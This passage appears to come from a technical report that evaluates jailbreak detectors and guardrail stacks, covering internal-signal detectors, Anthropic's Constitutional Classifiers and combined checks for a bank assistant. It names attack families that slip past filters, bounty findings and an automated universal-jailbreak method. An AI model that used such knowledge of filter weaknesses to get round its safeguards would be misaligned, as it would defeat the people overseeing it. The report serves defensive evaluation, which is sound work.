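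On Mistral, MTK had different gaps. It caught every SAA prompt but only 10.8% of the prompts from AutoDAN, which generates variations on jailbreak templates, and 12.4% of those from DrAttack, although the AUROC for both families was above 0.92.

Such gaps weren't limited to MTK. Of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% setting. Without SAA, nine combinations still had such a family. In eight of these nine, the family was Zulu, which consists of harmful requests written in Zulu.

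HiddenDetect missed SAA on Llama-3 because it usually scored the attacks below harmless prompts, giving an AUROC of 0.090. A developer would see that problem in the AUROC, and changing the threshold wouldn't fix it.

### What the detectors catch at 1%

Most developers of these detectors report results at a 5% false-alarm limit or give no fixed limit. At 5%, a busy assistant turns away one harmless message in 20. The table gives the average share of attacks caught across the twelve families, first at the 1% limit and then at 5%, with thresholds set using real users' prompts.

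| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

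The choice of false-alarm limit can change which detector performs best. On Llama-3, MTK has a higher average AUROC than the linear probe (0.962 versus 0.938) and catches more attacks at a 5% limit. At a 1% limit, the probe catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK, so a bank that chose by AUROC and ran its filter at 1% would have picked the weaker detector.

Tehabsim and colleagues point out that the table isn't a fair ranking of the published methods. They adapted GradSafe for every model except Llama-2. They also adapted HiddenDetect for text-only models, so its very low figures on Llama-3 and Mistral don't show how well it works on the image-and-text models it was designed for. The averages also weight each family equally, whether it has 500 prompts or 19, and three of the twelve families are variants of one attack.

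Zhang and colleagues report a much higher figure for MTK, 74% at a 1% false-alarm limit. This figure covers only one kind of attack, an optimised suffix, so it is weak evidence of the average over many kinds. At a 0.1% limit, their figure for the same attack was 19%, and they concede that every method they tested performed poorly at that level.

The linear probe did best at the 1% false-alarm limit on three of the four models, even though it's the simplest detector and needs the least compute. Its main weakness is probably its training data, which contained plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined why probes that read the hidden state at a prompt's last token miss jailbreaks. Such a probe learns a direction in the space of hidden states that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes in the paper missed jailbreaks whose hidden states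 no longer lay far along that direction. Reading a larger part of the prompt didn't reliably help.

Windowed perplexity shows the opposite pattern to MTK. Its average AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60, not much better than guessing, but at the 1% setting it caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, and 25.2% of them on Vicuna. SAA's suffixes are so improbable that they score higher than almost any normal message. The filter caught few of the other attacks, many of which are fluent. Without SAA, its average detection rate at the 1% setting falls to between 4% and 10%, depending on the model.

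On Llama-2 at the 1% setting, this old and simple filter caught more attacks on average than MTK (17.1% compared with 12.5%) and raised fewer false alarms, although MTK's average AUROC was 0.935.

A developer could run the two kinds of detector together. On Llama-3, the linear probe caught no SAA prompts, so adding windowed perplexity would raise the average at the 1% setting from 41.6% to at least 50%. The combined false-positive rate could be as high as 1.4%, the sum of the two rates in the test. To stay within 1%, the developer might have to raise both thresholds and lose some of the gain.

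### Changing the reference prompts

A detector such as MTK scores a new prompt by comparing it with stored ones, so its results depend on which prompts the developer stored. The MTK software picks the stored prompts at random from larger collections. Tehabsim and colleagues drew new sets of stored prompts for Mistral and kept everything else the same, including the attack prompts. The share of SAA prompts that MTK caught ranged from 0% to 100%.

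The published settings look fortunate. The software comes with a fixed random seed for each model, which determines the references, the sample of attacks and the outlier detector. Among about 50 seeds, the supplied one gave the highest average AUROC for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna and the second-highest for Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues don't suggest why. A developer who draws new references should expect a somewhat lower average, and perhaps a very different result for a particular attack. With the supplied seed, MTK caught every SAA prompt on Mistral, but the median detection rate over 50 seeds was 30.3%.

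Random draws show that the references matter, but not how a deliberate change would affect the results. To test this, the researchers replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with SAA-style prompts, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts from the same source as the originals. They reset the threshold each time and averaged the results over three sets of references.

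| Model | SAA caught: original | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: SAA-style references | Other eleven families: original | Other eleven families: control | Other eleven families: SAA-style references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
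| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references completely closed the gap for SAA, but detection on the other families fell by six or seven percentage points. The average detection rate over all twelve families rose by only two or three points. On Llama-2, the loss on the other families was no larger than in the control, so the replacement itself probably caused it. On Mistral, MTK caught fewer SAA prompts than before and almost none from the other families, and its average over the twelve families fell from 47% to 11%.

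These results are a good reason to retest every other attack family after adding examples of a missed attack. A developer who checked only SAA on Llama-3 would see a rise from 0.2% to 100% and miss the drop elsewhere.

MTK's scoring method helps explain such results, because its outlier detector learns what is normal for harmless prompts and flags anything different, harmful or not. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references among their nearest neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did. This doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' account, in which a jailbreak can be detected because it passes close to harmful references.

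Some of MTK's ability to rank SAA prompts on Llama-2 came from errors in a data set. Three of the harmful references for this model were entries with formatting errors, and they were often close to SAA prompts. Over 50 random draws, the AUROC for SAA tended to rise with the number of such entries (rank correlation 0.83), and replacing them with normal harmful prompts lowered it.

Probes depend on their examples in a similar way. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, so they had partly learned to detect alarming language. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a starker case in probes meant to detect instructions hidden in an agent's tool output. On the usual test, a classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths, and nothing from the model,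 had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath fixed much of this by adding harmless counterparts of the attacks to the training data, such as the same conversation without the injected instruction. In applications seen in training, false alarms on these harmless conversations fell from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model. With the threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended on the model and on how the developer set the threshold. These results are more encouraging than those of the MTK experiment because the added examples were harmless and taught the probes what to ignore, rather than being samples of one more attack.

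### 100 attacks in 100,000 prompts

Because attacks are rare, even a 1% false-alarm limit can produce more false alarms than detections. If an assistant receives 100,000 prompts and 100 are attacks, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms and detect at most 100 attacks. The linear probe on Llama-3, which had the highest average detection rate at the 1% setting, stayed below both limits on the 500 test prompts from real users, flagging 0.4% at the 1% setting and 3.0% at the 5% setting.

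| Setting | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks as share of flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 58 | 400 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 68 | 32 | 3,000 | 2.2% |

Moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting catches 26 more attacks but flags 2,600 more harmless prompts, or 100 for every extra attack caught. If an employee spent one minute on each flagged prompt, the review would take about seven hours at the 1% setting and 51 hours at the 5% setting. If the filter blocked flagged prompts automatically, 3,000 customers with ordinary questions would get a refusal at the 5% setting.

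The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is rough because it comes from two flagged prompts out of 500. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 1.4%, which would mean between 50 and 1,400 false alarms instead of 400. A bank could get a firmer estimate by counting how many of its customers' messages the filter flags in a week, before letting it block anything.

The table assumes an equal mix of all twelve attack families, and a different mix could change the number caught. If all 100 attacks were SAA prompts, the probe would catch none at either setting, while the perplexity filter would catch all of them. An attacker needs only one method that works and has no reason to send an equal mix, so the detection rate for the worst family may be more useful to the bank than the average.

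But a missed attack doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of giving harmful information that someone could act on. The 58 missed attacks at the 1% setting might therefore do much less damage than if each had produced a harmful answer.

All these figures are for published jailbreaks submitted unchanged. The study excludes adaptive attackers, who generally succeed more often. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the probe on Vicuna's middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the prompts that an attack had optimised against it.

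## Constitutional Classifiers: jailbreak filters in a production system

The best internal-signal detector in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests caught 41.6% of attacks on average, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Anthropic has built a filter that seems to do much better under a far stricter limit on false alarms. In December 2025 it flagged 0.05% of the traffic to one of Anthropic's Claude models, and testers found only one serious way past it in about 1,700 hours. But it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it relies on access and staff that few users of a general toolkit have. Anthropic also reports most of the filter's figures itself.

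### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, a pair of guard models trained on machine-written examples. The examples come from a list of rules in plain language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules name forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry. In the example in Anthropic's post about the system, they allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The developers turn the rules into classifiers in four steps:

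1. A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.
2. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. They add a pool of harmless prompts and answers from contractors.
4. They train one language model to classify prompts and another to classify answers.

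To cover a new kind of harm, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples, without collecting and labelling messages by hand.

Adding examples of the permitted categories improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, because the classifiers learned from them where forbidden content begins. In the version for chemical weapons, the permitted categories include phishing scams, counterfeit money and identity theft, since these have nothing to do with chemistry. A bank that installed that version would have a filter trained to allow requests for help with fraud.

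### Scoring an answer while the generator writes it

The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the generator answers. It also blocks any attempt to set up a code between the user and the model, regardless of what the message says, because the output classifier might not be able to read a coded answer.

After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates after the first four tokens are 0.02, 0.04, 0.35 and 0.71. The system stops at the fourth token, and the user sees only the first three. An application can therefore display text as it is generated, without waiting for a check on the finished answer.

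The classifier may stop an answer only after the user has seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. In 117 of the blocked answers, the text a user would have seen before the stop was already harmful. Counting those as failures lowers the share blocked to 95.5%.

### The tests of 2025

In the first large test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

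However, the classifiers in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. No bank could use them at that rate, and their resistance to attack is weak evidence that a version that refuses far less would also resist attack.

Willison objected to the goal because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed concerning gaps. Testers found such jailbreaks. In nine reports they got answers to more than six questions, and in over 30 they got an answer to the easiest one.

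Anthropic justifies the goal by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps and that an amateur needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker using an unguarded assistant completes each step 95% of the time. Based on their most successful tester's results, they assume that an attacker using the guarded assistant gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the other 40%, where the success rate is 50%. The average success rate per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50, or 0.77.

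The attacker's chance of finishing falls from 7.7% to about 0.0002% for a 50-step project, but only from 77% to 27% for a five-step one. The argument is therefore reasonable for long, difficult projects, though it assumes that the steps are independent and that attackers can't recover from a mistake. It is much weaker for harms that take only one answer, such as revealing another customer's balance.

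Anthropic then built a version that used less compute and covered only chemical weapons. Machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

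The 4.4% figure may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on their own collection of jailbreaks, within set limits on false alarms. The effect is probably small, since they had only two thresholds to adjust and thousands of prompts.

A research chemist would also have met many more refusals than the average user, because the classifiers flagged 1.5% of the harmless questions in one chemistry benchmark and 26% in a harder one. Refusals rose with wider coverage too. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons from the first test, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. That is more than four times the 0.38-point increase, although the two measures aren't quite the same.

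In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a demonstration of the classifiers by getting it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The demonstration was easier to attack than a real product for two reasons. An automated grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week. In normal operation, Anthropic could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the filter and retrain the classifiers on what they found. A toolkit user who never updates their filter is in a situation closer to the demonstration, although few banks will face hundreds of attackers competing for prizes.

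### Reading the prompt and answer together

Further testing turned up harmful answers that looked harmless without the prompt. The output classifier often missed these because it read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues released in January 2026, therefore replaces the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier". It reads the prompt, then reads the answer in that context as the model writes it.

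The first exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the expensive one had to read only about 10% of the traffic. In the production version, a linear probe on Claude's hidden states takes the place of the smaller classifier. An exchange passes through it as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes the answer, using the hidden states at all of the model's layers.
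2. If the score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier. About 5.5% of traffic reached this stage.
3. The system combines the two scores: 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score. If the result passes a second threshold, the answer stops.

The scores are raw numbers rather than probabilities, and a score above 0 means harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives 2, the classifier gives −3 and the second threshold is 0. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35, or −0.25, so the answer continues. The developers can set the first threshold low because a suspicious probe score leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 would go to the external classifier and about 50 would end in a refusal.

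The probe has to score each part of an exchange, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges, which is a problem for any filter that scores unfinished text. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead gave most of the weight to the tokens the probe rated most harmful. This weighting lets the probe give a harmless opening a low score, and it heavily penalizes confident false alarms.

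They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, because this takes less memory.

The probe was nearly as robust as the external classifier on recorded attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two was more robust than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, which suggests that they tend to miss different attacks.

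### How far the figures improved

The table compares the four systems Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Compute compared with the older pair | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
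| Older input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower compute use. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

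The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the paper's rates suggest, because the counts are so small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. Anthropic also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems. The results suggest that the new filter is safer, but they don't show precisely how much safer.

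A test that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one for the production version when the paper appeared.

Anthropic's headline figure for refusals, an 87% drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, also overstates the improvement. The 0.38% comes from the small sample of conversations in the 2025 paper. In the newer comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was only about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the production version.

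The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the filter flagged, including any real attacks, so the rate of false alarms could be lower, although Anthropic describes the figure as refusals of harmless queries. It comes from a month in which Anthropic tried the filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is far below the 0.4% of harmless prompts that the linear probe on Llama-3 flagged at its 1% setting, but that probe had to detect many kinds of harm. When a filter covers only a few rare subjects, much less ordinary conversation resembles an attack.

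### Results from outside the company

The most important outside result came on 17 February 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks. The institute believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The method also succeeded against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute warns that defences that look at one interaction at a time will struggle to stop it. Most filters in general toolkits work this way, judging each message or conversation separately and keeping no record of how often the same user has triggered them.

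Other companies' safeguards have weaknesses too. The institute's December 2025 review of leading AI systems found that safeguards were improving but that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

In the summer of 2026, the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned with a new classifier that blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the repair worked, but it doesn't show how the classifier would handle an attack its developers hadn't seen.

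Outside testing also depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic didn't give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. That model has relaxed safeguards and is available only to approved partners, so testing it might have revealed little about the filters on public models. But later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would also not get access to new models from either company. If that continues, buyers will have fewer independent results to compare with the developers' own.

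### What a toolkit user can copy

A bank can adopt the basic method without Anthropic's resources. It could write rules that forbid revealing another customer's details and permit questions about the customer's own account, then have a language model generate examples of forbidden and permitted messages. Anthropic needed a model without safety training to write about weapons, but an ordinary model should write most of the bank's examples. The bank could then train an open guard model on these examples and test it on real messages.

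The bank can also copy the two-stage design. Even without the probe, this design used 27.8% as much computing as the older system, though newer models and other optimisations account for part of that saving. An exchange classifier needs only the text of the prompt and the answer, so the bank could run one while a commercial generator streams its reply.

The probe is harder to copy because the bank would have to run an open model itself to read the hidden states. The work that supports the filter is even harder to copy. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic describes a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks and several ways to respond quickly when someone finds one. It also pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks and stolen login details. Some users get access without the output restrictions, but only after staff check their organisation and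 its security. The bounties alone cost $95,000 in the first test and $55,000 in the public demonstration. A toolkit maker could spread these costs over many customers, but one bank would struggle to justify them for a single assistant.

Testing the complete application is much cheaper. In the first bounty programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A bank can check for the same fault by sending a few prompts that its filter should block and recording exactly what reaches the customer's screen.

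## Running uncertainty, jailbreak, toxicity and hallucination checks together

There seems to be no published test of all four kinds of check in one system, but partial tests and some arithmetic give a fair idea of what a bank can expect when it runs them on the same messages. Each check covers a problem that the others miss. However, false alarms add up, and one kind of error gets past all four.

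The table shows what each check should do with five answers from the bank's assistant, assuming that it works as designed.

| Answer | Toxicity detector | Groundedness check | Uncertainty score | Jailbreak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic reply: insults a customer who complained about a fee | Flags | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Unsourced guess: gives a charge that no document covers, and a different one each time | Passes | Can't run | Flags | Passes |
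| Contradiction: gives a charge of 23.99% when the fee schedule gives another figure | Passes | Flags | Flags only if repeated answers differ | Passes |
| Polite harmful answer: explains courteously how to commit identity fraud, after a jailbreak | Passes | Can't run | Passes | Flags |
| Consistent false belief: gives last year's charge every time, with no document to check | Passes | Can't run | Passes | Passes |

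No check catches the consistent false belief. The bank needs something from outside the generator, such as a current fee schedule, to detect it.

The jailbreak filter checks the customer's message, so it can catch the polite harmful answer only if that message looks like a jailbreak attempt. If the customer asks for the same instructions in plain words, the bank needs a guard model trained on harmful subjects.

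The table also leaves out prompt injection, which a jailbreak filter may not cover. *SoK* tested LLM-based jailbreak filters on 203 injection prompts. The injections didn't divert the filters from their task, but the filters' ability to detect them was "modest at best".

### Checks that miss the same attacks

Developers often justify a second check by multiplying the two checks' miss rates, which is correct only if the checks miss attacks independently. In that case, if one check misses 27% of attacks and the other misses 22%, both will miss about 6% (0.27 × 0.22).

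The 27% and 22% come from Xin and colleagues' experiment with published jailbreaks. They are the shares of attacks that OpenAI's moderation service missed in the prompt and in the answer, respectively, when the PAIR attack targeted Mistral-7B. The service missed 18% in both the prompt and the answer, three times the share expected if the misses were independent. The table compares the service with three other filters on the same attack and generator.

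| Filter | Missed in prompt | Missed in answer | Missed in both, if independent | Missed in both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 27% | 22% | 6% | 18% |
| Llama Guard | 13% | 24% | 3% | 9% |
| InjecGuard | 72% | 71% | 51% | 53% |
| o3 | 27% | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |

OpenAI's service missed two-thirds of the answers when it had missed the prompt, but only about 5% when it had flagged the prompt. Its output check therefore mostly flagged attacks that the input check had already stopped. This is probably because the same model judged both texts, and a request disguised as something innocent tends to get an answer in the same style. However, o3 also judged both texts and missed just as many prompts, and it caught practically all of those attacks when it checked the answers. The overlap varies between filters, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

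GPT-4 classified the answers to 94% of the attacks as harmful, so 6% of the attacks failed. The service missed 18% of the attacks at both checks. Even if those included every failed attack, a harmful answer got past both checks in at least 12% of attempts.

In a 2026 test, the output check added even less. When Chang and colleagues attacked ChatGLM3-6B, OpenAI's service flagged 39.5% of the prompts, and checking the answers too raised detection to 39.6%. For Llama Guard 4, detection rose from 67.6% to 72.0%. Some of the undetected prompts may have led to harmless answers, which an output check should pass. The smallest differences are also unreliable. With GPT-3.5 as the target, Llama Guard 4's detection rate fell from 69.4% to 69.1% when the answers were checked too, which can't be right if a flag at either stage counts as a detection.

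Multiplying miss rates is even less useful for a stack of four different checks, because usually only one of them can detect a given problem. Suppose the jailbreak filter misses 10% of polite harmful answers, and the toxicity detector, groundedness check and uncertainty score miss 95%, 98% and 97%. Even if the misses were independent, all four checks would miss 9%, so the three extra checks would catch only one more of these answers in 100.

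### Four small false-alarm rates

False alarms combine in a similar way. If four checks each flag 2% of harmless messages and always flag the same ones, the application blocks 2%. If they never flag the same ones, it blocks 8%. If their false alarms are independent, the share is

1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%

For 100,000 harmless messages, that means anywhere from 2,000 to 8,000 refusals.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is realistic for one guard model. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper about filtering encrypted messages, Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. GradSafe and JBShield, two detectors that read a model's internal signals, rejected three prompts and one prompt respectively. An application that ran all three would reject between 33 and 37 of the prompts, so nearly all its false alarms would come from Llama Guard. The paper attributes the lower rates to more permissive rules,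 so the other two aren't necessarily better filters.

In the bank's stack, the uncertainty check would probably cause the most false alarms. In the UQLM section's example, withholding doubtful answers blocked 100 of 800 correct ones, or 12.5%. Three other checks with false alarm rates of 2% each would bring the total to between 12.5% and 18.5%, or 17.6% if the false alarms were independent. The bank could reduce this by adding a warning to doubtful answers instead of withholding them.

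It could also set stricter thresholds for every check. If the four checks rarely flag the same messages, each could flag only about 0.5% of harmless messages to keep the total at about 2%. Each check would then catch fewer real problems, so a fair test of adding a second check should compare the pair with a single check set to the same total false-alarm rate.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares a version of the Jev scorer that filters only prompts with one that also reviews selected answers. When both refused the same share of harmless prompts, reviewing answers helped a little on the set used for evaluation but not consistently on held-out prompts. The paper suggests that a carefully tuned input filter may be the better choice when simplicity or compute use matters. It doesn't test combinations of safety and truth checks, where the second check can detect a problem that the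 first would miss at any threshold.

### Delay, order and parallel running

Guard models have become fast enough that one or two add little delay. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports timings for 15 guard models from a single run in September 2026, with one request at a time. The median time ranged from 14 milliseconds for the paper's own model to 243 for an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 4 took 86. The fastest model also wrongly flagged 27% of harmless texts across the paper's full set of benchmarks.

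Timings from different experiments aren't comparable. HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 14 milliseconds under one server configuration and 33 under another. Prompt Guard took 0.219 seconds for both checks in Xin and colleagues' experiment but 10.28 seconds in a comparison in *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). In that comparison, the SelfGrader jailbreak filter took 0.77 seconds and the generator took 0.86, so waiting for the filter to finish before starting the generator would almost double the total time.

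In a full stack, the arrangement of the checks can matter more than the speed of any one guard model. The next table combines measured times from several sources: 63 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 as the toxicity check, 14 for a small jailbreak filter, 910 for an answer from a 70-billion-parameter model, and 45 for a groundedness check. The 300 milliseconds for the uncertainty score, which needs two extra answers and a comparison, is an assumption.

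| Stage | One after another | In parallel where possible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity and jailbreak checks on the customer's message | 77 ms | 63 ms |
| The answer and two extra answers | 2,730 ms | 910 ms |
| Toxicity check, groundedness check and comparison of answers | 408 ms | 300 ms |
| Total | 3,215 ms | 1,273 ms |

The checks add 2.3 seconds when run one after another and less than 0.4 seconds when run in parallel. The figures come from different machines, so the totals don't predict the delay in any real product, but most of the difference comes from generating the three answers at the same time. Even with parallel checks, the customer would notice more than the added delay, because the application can no longer display the answer as the generator writes it.

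The application could save another 63 milliseconds by starting the generator before the input checks finish and discarding the answer if they block the message. This is reasonable for a chat assistant but dangerous for an agent, which might transfer money before the filter blocks the request.

Putting a jailbreak filter first saves little computation when attacks are rare. If the filter blocks 1% of messages, the generator does at most about 1% less work. The bank would save much more by computing an uncertainty score only when it has no source for a groundedness check. If its documents cover 80% of questions, it would generate two extra answers for only 20% of them, averaging 1.4 answers per question instead of three.

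The available measurements of combined checks also suggest a moderate delay. In NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, adding content-safety, jailbreak and topic checks to an assistant raised the average response time from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds. Content safety, which ran on both prompts and answers, added 0.38 seconds, topic control 0.08 and jailbreak detection 0.07. In a personal blog post, *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, zihaoliu measured a median delay of 443 milliseconds for NeMo Guardrails, which was 6.8% of the response time and not statistically significant. Neither set-up included an uncertainty score, which would add the most computation.

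### When the checks disagree

Developers usually block a message if any safety check flags it. To get fewer false alarms, they could require two checks to agree, but they would then catch fewer attacks. In the PAIR example, OpenAI's service flagged either the prompt or the answer in 82% of attacks, but both in only 69%.

Truth checks need a different rule, because a groundedness check and an uncertainty score use different evidence. If the assistant gives last year's fee with low uncertainty but the current fee schedule contradicts it, the bank should follow the schedule and block the answer.

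The opposite conflict is harder to settle. Suppose the assistant answers 23.99% and the groundedness check passes it by mistake, because that figure appears in the schedule as the charge for late payments. If the extra answers contain other figures, the uncertainty score is high and is the only warning. But the score could also be high because the schedule is confusingly written, even though the answer is right. A bank that always trusted the groundedness check would miss this warning, so a sensible rule is to send such answers to a person or ask the customer to confirm the fee with staff.

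Refusals cause another conflict. If the generator answers "I can't help with that", a strict groundedness check may flag the sentence because the fee schedule doesn't contain it. The customer still gets a refusal, but the bank's log records a hallucination. Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent avoids a similar problem by first checking whether the generator has refused. If so, it returns the refusal without further analysis. The bank could do the same before running its truth checks.

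One check can also interfere with another through the text they share. A groundedness check needs the retrieved passages, so a developer may give every check the same full prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested how this affects guard models, using 1,569 safe questions, many of which sound dangerous. With five retrieved passages added, input guard models changed their verdict in about 14% of cases. Two-thirds of the changes corrected a false alarm, but the other third, roughly one question in 20 overall, turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

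The verdicts changed about as often for unsafe questions. The bank should therefore give its jailbreak filter only the customer's message and check retrieved passages separately for injections. The same study found that retrieved passages also affected output guard models, so the bank should test those models' thresholds with the exact text they will receive in use.

### Can an uncertainty score detect a jailbreak?

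An ordinary uncertainty score can't detect attacks, because a harmful answer can be correct. If the generator can accurately describe how to commit a certain fraud and a jailbreak gets it to do so, ten sampled answers may all describe the same method. Their semantic entropy would then be close to 0. A score that could also detect attacks would let the bank drop one of its four checks.

A safety filter based on the score would tend to block harmful instructions that the generator had made up and pass correct ones, which are more dangerous. The filter might flag a prompt if the generator refused in five of ten samples and complied in the other five, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. But a harmless question with two equally common answers would get the same score.

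Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for a more useful signal in the generator's uncertainty about the prompt. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, they read the hidden states at eight layers of three open models. At each token, they converted the hidden state into a probability distribution over the next token and calculated its entropy.

Average entropy was an inconsistent signal. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, it separated one set of harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.889 for Qwen3-8B, 0.669 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.617 for Gemma-7b. The share of token-to-token steps in which entropy fell worked better on Llama and Gemma, and slightly better on Qwen3. For example, if the entropy values for a five-token prompt are 4.0, 3.6, 3.7, 3.1 and 2.8, entropy falls in three of the four steps, for a score of 0.75. If the same values come in the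 order 3.1, 3.7, 2.8, 4.0 and 3.6, the average is the same, but entropy falls in only two steps and the score is 0.5.

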